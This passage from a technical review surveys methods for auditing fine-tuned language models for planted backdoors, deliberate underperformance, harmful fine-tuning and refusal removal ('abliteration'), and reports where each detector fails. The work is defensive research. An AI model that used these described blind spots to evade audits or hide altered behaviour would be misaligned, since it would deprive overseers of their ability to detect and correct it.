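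*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Llama 3.3 70B and a much wider range of planted behaviors. It also added a round of preference optimization that favored accurate reports over invented ones. An investigator agent using the adapter succeeded on 59% of attempts on *AuditBench*, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in the same tests. The *AuditBench* paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the adapter's lead is small.

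Wider coverage came with many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the base model, many of the behaviors it reported came from its training set and were absent from the base model. In another test, the adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers about two models trained to underperform on purpose, but also in 15.8% of answers about models without that behavior. Its reports also depended on its training examples. Adding models with harmless roles, such as a careful medical expert, to the training set lowered the rate of correct reports on one group of misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The adapter seems to learn which kinds of behavior are likely as well as how to recognize them.

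These experiments used deliberately planted behaviors. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (August 2026) tested self-description on 213 fine-tunes from Hugging Face whose training tasks were not necessarily related to safety, so any change in safety might be an unintended side effect. They measured each model's compliance with harmful requests and trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither. They tried a standard adapter and a new design that processes the outputs of the base weights and the update separately.

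The table shows the share of correct answers for fine-tunes that were not in the adapters' training data. "New categories" means that the type of harmful request was also absent from that data.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common label | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
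| Classifier on activations | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| New design | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

The standard adapter beat the constant answer in only one of the four columns. A constant answer scores well on accuracy when one label is common, and the adapters did better on a score that weights the three labels equally, but the simple classifier often matched them there. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone show no clear practical advantage for self-description. Its main attraction is that it can also produce a written account, and in a separate test the adapters' accounts were much better than those of fine-tuned models without an adapter. For an auditor who only needs to know whether a model became riskier, measuring the answers to harmful requests remains more reliable.

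### Reading a summary of the weights

Bulut's November 2026 experiment obtains a description without running the fine-tuned model on any text. A script compares the weights of the base and fine-tuned models and writes a one-page summary with two tables of 40 rows. The first table lists the tokens most closely aligned with the main directions of the weight update. For the second, the script takes 115 tokens from the correct answers to six example tasks, passes each one through the last feed-forward layer of both models, and lists the five tokens whose scores the update raises most.

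The backdoor in the main test changed the ending of web addresses from ".test" to ".invalid". One row of a typical summary showed that the update made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", which none of 22 clean reference updates did. The reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, read the summary along with the example tasks and the brief. It correctly described the replacement in all 40 of the backdoored full fine-tunes it flagged. Its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the backdoor. It flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed those rows, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows.

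Reading the summary may be the easy part, though. A short script that searched it for new words in web addresses had a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, which was not statistically significantly different from the language model's 92.8%. Bulut had also designed the summary around this type of backdoor. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to a different ending, but only 6 of 15 that sent an additional request and none of 12 that changed a single character. It flagged 2 of 16 models with harmful changes that another language model had proposed.

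The reviewer found none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the last feed-forward layer was the same in both models and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only seven adapters. The backdoors did work, and the same reviewer found 41 of the adapters by comparing the models' token probabilities. A summary designed for attention matrices might do better, but an auditor can't treat a clean result from this summary as evidence that an adapter is safe.

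### Access, false reports and rare behavior

The methods require different things of an auditor, and their error rates come from different tests, so the table describes their strengths but does not rank them.

| Method | Access needed | False reports | Rare behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts (Kempf and colleagues; Pope and colleagues) | Text answers from both models | Held-out prompts expose weak hypotheses; Pope and colleagues aim for at most 5% false among those accepted | Missed unless the prompts elicit it |
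| Diffing agent (Google DeepMind) | Text answers from both models to prompts of its choice | Low on identical models | Can search for it, but often gets the trigger wrong |
| Self-description (Goel and colleagues; Shenoy and colleagues) | Fine-tuned weights and an adapter trained on many labeled fine-tunes of the same base | High in the broader version | Can name a behavior without its trigger |
| Weight summary (Bulut) | Both sets of weights, clean reference updates and a brief | 7 of 320 clean full fine-tunes | Needs no trigger, but missed most unfamiliar kinds of change |
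| Probability comparison (Bulut) | Token probabilities from both models, clean reference updates and a brief | 1 of 160 clean full fine-tunes | Found the main backdoor without its trigger |

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service has more information than most outside auditors. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, give their agent the training data as well as both models, so it can choose its questions after reading the data. Self-description requires much more preparation, because someone has to build hundreds or thousands of labeled fine-tunes for each base model. Applying the finished adapter to a new fine-tune then takes little work.

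Fixed prompts cover rare behavior least well, since a random sample will usually miss a rare trigger. Self-description and weight summaries avoid this problem, but the statements they produce still need testing. For example, an auditor who learns that a model has a hidden interest in basketball, but not what triggers it, may see nothing unusual in hundreds of sampled answers.

Token probabilities can help in that situation. Bulut compared the models on prompts without a trigger. The models almost never wrote "invalid" on these prompts, but the update made it noticeably more likely where a correct answer continued with "test". An auditor with a specific hypothesis could look for similar increases, for instance by checking whether words about basketball have become more likely in ordinary answers. Bulut did not test this against an attacker who trains the model to hide such increases.

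## Auditing a checkpoint for harmful fine-tuning or tampering

An auditor who receives a checkpoint may want to know whether someone altered the file, whether fine-tuning changed the model more than the supplier declared, or whether the change made the model harmful. These questions need different evidence. A hash can show that the file is intact but can't measure how much fine-tuning changed the model, and even a large change can be harmless.

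### Was the file altered?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of a 16 GB checkpoint gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the auditor's copy matches the one the publisher signed, the copy is identical to the publisher's file.

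A hash mismatch shows only that the files differ. Converting the weights from float32 to bfloat16 changes the hash, and so does editing descriptive text stored in the file. A matching hash shows that the model is the one the publisher released, but that model could still be unsafe.

Hashes can confirm that an auditor has the right base model, which is necessary for every measure that subtracts the base weights. They can also confirm that users receive the same checkpoint the auditor examined. Comparing the fine-tuned checkpoint's hash with the base's is pointless, because the two are supposed to differ.

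### Was the change larger than declared?

An auditor can repeat the declared fine-tuning recipe and compare the norm of the resulting weight update with that of the checkpoint's actual update, although rounding and reparameterization can distort these norms. European Union law instead measures the change by the amount of computing used to make it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to, among other things, prepare technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover when this happens. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the modification must significantly change the model's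 generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a modification counts as significant if it takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

Most fine-tuning won't reach this threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that does reach it has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the Commission's timetable, fines can begin on August 2, 2026. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether several smaller modifications by the same company are counted together.

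Fine-tuning can change a model's dispositions with far less computing than the threshold of a third of the original training. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took only 1.8% as much computing as training GPT-3, and harmful fine-tuning can take much less. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the threshold.

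Bao and colleagues trained models on about that much data. In some runs, 1% of the examples showed the model complying with harmful requests, and in matched runs the same 1% showed it refusing them. The success rate of attacks meant to draw out harmful answers was higher after training with the compliance examples than with the refusals, by 38 percentage points on a Llama model and 12 on a Qwen model. Both kinds of run used nearly the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold could have separated them.

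Compute has practical advantages over the other measures. A developer can record it during training, and neither rounding nor the choice of test prompts affects it. But an auditor can't determine it from a checkpoint and has to rely on the developer's records. A developer can also use a lot of compute to make a change that hardly matters.

Regulators have considered measuring behavior more directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses comparing two models' capability profiles or individual answers, as well as using compute and data as proxies. The Commission (2025) says this work informed the guidelines. A rule based on answers would follow changes in disposition more closely, but regulators would have to agree on the prompts. Compute seems reasonable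 for deciding who must keep records, but much less so for deciding which models need a safety audit.

### Does the update resemble harmful training?

TRACE, which Bao and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for harmful fine-tuning using only the model's weights. It compares an unknown update with reference fine-tunes of the same base model. The researchers trained some references to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary useful work such as chat, mathematics and programming. The full set has 16 references of each kind for every base model.

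They average the updates of each kind, then average the refusal and useful-work results to get a single harmless reference. If μ_harm and μ_harmless are the two references, TRACE finds the mixture of them that comes closest to the unknown update Δθ:

minimize ‖Δθ − a·μ_harm − b·μ_harmless‖², with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

The score is the harmful reference's share of the mixture:

s = a / (a + b)

Suppose a model has two weights, with μ_harm = (2, 1) and μ_harmless = (1, 2). An unknown update of (5, 4) equals 2·μ_harm + 1·μ_harmless, so *a* = 2, *b* = 1, and the score is 2/3. The score doesn't depend on the update's length. For example, doubling the update to (10, 8) doubles both *a* and *b* and leaves the score at 2/3.

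The score also leaves out any part of the update that the references don't contain. If the model has a third weight that neither reference changes, an update of (5, 4, 100) still scores 0.67, although the mixture explains almost none of it. An auditor should therefore also check how much of the update the mixture leaves unexplained.

The score follows the share of training examples that were harmful more closely than the number of harmful examples. Across training sets of 50 to 200 examples, the share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in the score, compared with 61% to 76% for the number. But on Qwen3-14B, the score averaged 0.10 when no examples were harmful and 0.85 when all of them were, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that 67% of the examples were harmful.

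The matched controls are the strongest evidence that TRACE responds to the training objective and not only to harmful subject matter. TRACE separated models trained to comply with harmful prompts from models trained to refuse them with an AUROC of 0.84 when those prompts made up 1% of the data, 0.96 at 2%, and 1.00 at 10%.

Bao and colleagues also compared TRACE with the length of the update and with versions of Watch the Weights and three other published methods. PEFTGuard (Zhen Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a classifier for finding backdoors in adapters. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) classifies adapters by features such as their singular values. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) measures how much a model's activations have shifted. The table gives the average AUROC over four base models.

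| Method | Harmful vs. useful training | Harmful training vs. matched refusals | New source of harmful data | Entirely new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of update | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Singular-value statistics (Paul) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Watch the Weights, adapted | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CANARY, rebuilt | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
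| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRACE leads by a wide margin in every column. In the tests on new data, the harmful runs contained at least 5% harmful examples, and smaller shares are the hardest to detect, so the near-perfect results there don't mean that new data is easier to judge.

The comparison also favors TRACE in some ways. The original Watch the Weights monitors other matrices and flags individual inputs, so the researchers had to adapt it to score whole checkpoints. They rebuilt CANARY from its description because they found no official code. Their version of Paul's method used one layer's singular values and left out the directions of the singular vectors, which Paul found far more informative.

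TRACE's references don't have to be trained with exactly the same recipe as the audited model. Using references trained with LoRA, it could still rank fully fine-tuned models by their harmful share, with Spearman correlations of at least 0.92, and the reverse also worked. Changing the learning rate or number of steps barely affected the ranking but could shift the scores, so a threshold chosen for one recipe may not suit another. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and leave reinforcement learning and multi-stage training to future work.

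### Adapters made by different training methods

Paul's April 2026 study shows that a detector can work well within one training method but fail badly on another. It used 38 rank-8 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten "healthy" adapters came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Another 14 came from direct preference optimization (DPO) with the preferences reversed, which taught the model to prefer harmful answers in eight cases and unhelpful ones in six. Ten more came from a method that writes a change directly into the adapter without step-by-step training. The last four were left over from an earlier trial.

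A simple classifier perfectly separated healthy adapters from altered ones. That result alone is weak evidence that it detects harm, because only the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning. The classifier may have learned to recognize the training method instead.

Comparing the two kinds of DPO adapter avoids this problem because both used the same settings and differed only in their data. The classifier again reached an AUROC of 1.00, though on only about five test adapters. In a trial with six DPO adapters, the size of the update gave an AUROC of 0.275, while measures of its shape gave 1.00.

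Paul then measured how often 24 of the models complied with 330 harmful requests. The classifier's score had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the compliance rate, but it hardly measured severity. Healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and DPO adapters near 0.999, whatever their effect on behavior. The average compliance rate was 11% for healthy adapters, 15% for those trained to prefer unhelpful answers and 27% for those trained to prefer harmful ones.

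Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, those with longer updates almost always complied more, with a correlation of about 0.99 between length and compliance. Both grew as training continued. Length may therefore help an auditor judge severity once they know what kind of training took place, but they can't identify the kind from length.

The classifier failed on the adapters made without step-by-step training, scoring every one of them below every DPO adapter (an AUROC of 0.00). Paul concludes that a weight monitor needs separate calibration for each training method. But these adapters made the model produce gibberish, so it isn't clear how the classifier would perform on a working model altered by an unfamiliar method. The gibberish also showed that automated judges can be unreliable, because one safety classifier labeled 99% of it unsafe while GPT-4o found nothing harmful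 in 300 responses.

### Evidence of training and evidence of harm

A detector can find traces of harmful data in a model that doesn't behave harmfully, as in the main result of Parekh's CANARY. The method runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 unlabeled prompts and passes the difference in their activations through a sparse autoencoder. It then discards features associated with writing style and measures the squared length of what remains. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, it perfectly separated clean fine-tunes from those whose data contained 1% harmful medical advice.

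Parekh found no harmful output from the models with less than 7.5% harmful data, even after amplifying the effects of fine-tuning. But the test used 30 prompts, and a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time would give none on 30 prompts about 21% of the time. The models may have had a weak harmful tendency or none at all. In either case, CANARY's result is evidence about the training data, so the auditor still has to find out how the model behaves.

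CANARY was less accurate on other models. Its AUROC was about 0.82 on SmolLM2-1.7B and between 0.82 and 0.86 on rank-4 LoRA adapters. Bao and colleagues rebuilt CANARY and got 0.66 to 0.73 on larger models with rank-8 adapters. Some of that drop may come from differences between their version and the original.

Parekh's figures also raise doubt about whether the score measures harmful content. If it did, the gap between contaminated and clean models should widen as the harmful share grows. The gap was 3.28 standard deviations at 1%, 2.99 at 10% and 3.67 at 20%, so something other than the amount of harmful data may have produced most of it. Parekh's formula for the detection limit assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the harmful share. With the constants given for the Qwen model, it predicts an AUROC of only about 0.62 at 1%, far below the reported 1.00.

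Bao and colleagues tested the link between TRACE's score and behavior more directly by attacking 300 checkpoints in four ways. The score's correlation with the attacks' success rate was 0.72 to 0.93, but after they controlled for the type and length of training, it fell to 0.52 for Llama, 0.31 for Qwen, 0.30 for OLMo and −0.18 for Mistral. TRACE is therefore much better for detecting harmful training than for judging which of two harmful fine-tunes is worse.

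Backdoors are harder to detect. Bao and colleagues trained models that gave toxic answers at least 99.7% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger and at most 0.5% of the time when it didn't. On models trained with varying proportions of backdoored data, TRACE had an AUROC of 0.232, so it usually ranked backdoored models as less harmful than clean ones.

Adding 24 backdoored reference fine-tunes for each base model raised the average AUROC to 0.721, with results ranging from 0.56 on OLMo to 0.99 on Qwen. With only eight, the average was still about 0.35. The references and test models shared the same trigger and data source, so an unfamiliar backdoor would probably be harder to find. The extra references made TRACE slightly worse at its original task, lowering the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.87 for harmful versus useful training and from 1.00 to 0.95 on entirely new data.

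### Has someone removed the refusals?

Some publicly shared models are "abliterated", meaning someone has edited them to stop refusing requests. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, July 2026) combines one signal from activations with one from weights to detect these models. Because the method targets a single kind of tampering, it can use signals that would be unreliable in a general audit.

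The activation signal starts with a trusted reference model, usually the base. Hurtado runs it on harmful and harmless prompts and takes the difference between the average activations as the direction of refusal. The gap is the distance between the two averages along that direction. The signal is the ratio

ρ = gap in the suspect model / gap in the reference model

If the gap is 8 in the reference and 2 in the suspect, ρ is 0.25. A ρ near 1 suggests the refusal mechanism is intact, and a ρ near 0 suggests someone has removed it.

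The weight signal is the share of the update's energy in its strongest direction:

E₁ = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

For a single matrix, E₁ is 1 divided by the stable rank of the update. Hurtado averages E₁ over two kinds of matrix in the middle layers. Removing refusals tends to concentrate the update in very few directions, so E₁ is close to 1.

The final score puts the two signals on a common scale and adds them:

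score = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above the average of a comparison group. Suppose ρ averages 0.7 in that group with a standard deviation of 0.3, and E₁ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model with ρ = 0.1 and E₁ = 0.9 is two standard deviations below average on ρ and two above on E₁, so its score is 4.

Hurtado tested the score on 57 uncensored models and 37 with harmless changes, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Gemma families. The AUROC was 0.95 for the combined score, 0.90 for the weight signal and 0.84 for the activation signal. At the chosen threshold, the audit caught 53 of the 57 uncensored models and flagged five of the 37 harmless ones. When Hurtado set the threshold without using models from the family under test, the audit caught 90% of the uncensored models and flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

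The weight and activation signals work well together because they fail in different cases. An activation signal that follows one direction can miss edits that remove refusal along several directions at once, but the weight signal can still detect them because the update is concentrated. The weight signal also responds to concentrated changes unrelated to refusal, which the activation signal helps rule out.

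The weight signal doesn't distinguish edits that remove refusals from edits that add them. In one check, Hurtado trained an uncensored model to refuse again, and E₁ was still 1.0. The 37 harmless models included none with strengthened refusals, so the false-alarm rate may be higher in practice. Another limit is that a language model assigned the labels by judging whether the models answered harmful requests. A second judge from a different developer agreed on 55 of the 59 models it checked.

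The audit can still work despite some honest mistakes about the reference. When Hurtado compared an uncensored Qwen3 assistant with the pretrained model instead of the original assistant, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still enough for detection. But the reference must be genuine, so Hurtado recommends identifying it by a hash signed by the publisher, or by equally strong evidence of its origin, instead of relying on the uploader's word. Even then, someone who knows the test may be able to defeat it.

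### Using the training data as well

A company that sells fine-tuning can also check the customer's training data for harmful examples, but this can miss data that makes a model harmful. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini studied eight harmful fine-tunes of GPT models in which the fine-tuning data had passed an ordinary content filter. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also showed, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

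Egler and colleagues gave their AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, both models and the training data. The agent ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of the eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones. The table shows the share of audits of harmful fine-tunes that the agent flagged at different false-alarm rates.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | AUROC |
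|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Training data, questions and a tailored safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
| Training data and questions, with ten audits and a final reviewer | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

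Asking the models questions was almost useless on its own because most of them misbehaved only in particular circumstances. The agent had to work out those circumstances from the fine-tuning data, so reading it helped a great deal, even though a filter that looked at one example at a time had found nothing. A summary of the whole dataset also helped the agent find a fine-tune in which only 1% of the data was harmful.

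At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best detection rate was 56.2%, but the setup with the highest AUROC reached only 47.7%. An auditor should therefore choose a method by its detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate rather than by its AUROC.

The 56.2% detection rate is also fragile. With only 100 audits of benign fine-tunes, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Allowing that one false alarm raised the detection rate from 6.2% to 56.2% when all tools were available. The benign audits covered only five different fine-tunes, too few to represent everything customers do.

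Some false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. The researchers counted this fine-tune as benign because nobody meant to cause harm. A company looking for malicious customers might accept that label, but an auditor checking whether the model became less safe should not.

### How many flags are right

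Suppose 1% of 10,000 checkpoints are bad, and a test flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It flags 90 of the 100 bad checkpoints and 990 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 90 of the 1,080 flagged checkpoints, or about 8%, are bad.

These rates are close to those Hurtado measured on model families that weren't used to set the threshold. With only 37 harmless models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. If the audit catches 90% of bad models and 1% of all models are bad, between 4% and 23% of its flags would be correct. At the best auditing agent's reported rates, about 36% of its flags would be correct. If its true false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 1%, that share would fall to about 10%.

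A clean result is more informative in this example. Ten of the 8,920 unflagged checkpoints are bad, so a clean result lowers the chance that a checkpoint is bad from 1% to about 0.1%. This applies only to the kinds of tampering the test can detect. A clean result from the original version of TRACE gives no such assurance about backdoors.

Running a second test on every flagged model helps a lot if its mistakes differ from the first test's. With the same error rates, the second test would flag 81 of the 90 bad models and 99 of the 990 good ones, so 45% of the models still flagged would be bad. Two weight tests built on the same reference fine-tunes would probably share many mistakes. A behavioral test aimed at the suspected change is a better second check, and it also shows whether the model is harmful.

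To use any of these figures, an auditor needs a threshold and a reliable estimate of its false-alarm rate. Bao and colleagues report AUROC for TRACE but no threshold for general use. An auditor could choose a threshold by scoring new harmless fine-tunes of the same base, but this takes many runs. If none of 32 such fine-tunes exceeds the threshold, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 harmless fine-tunes with no false alarms.
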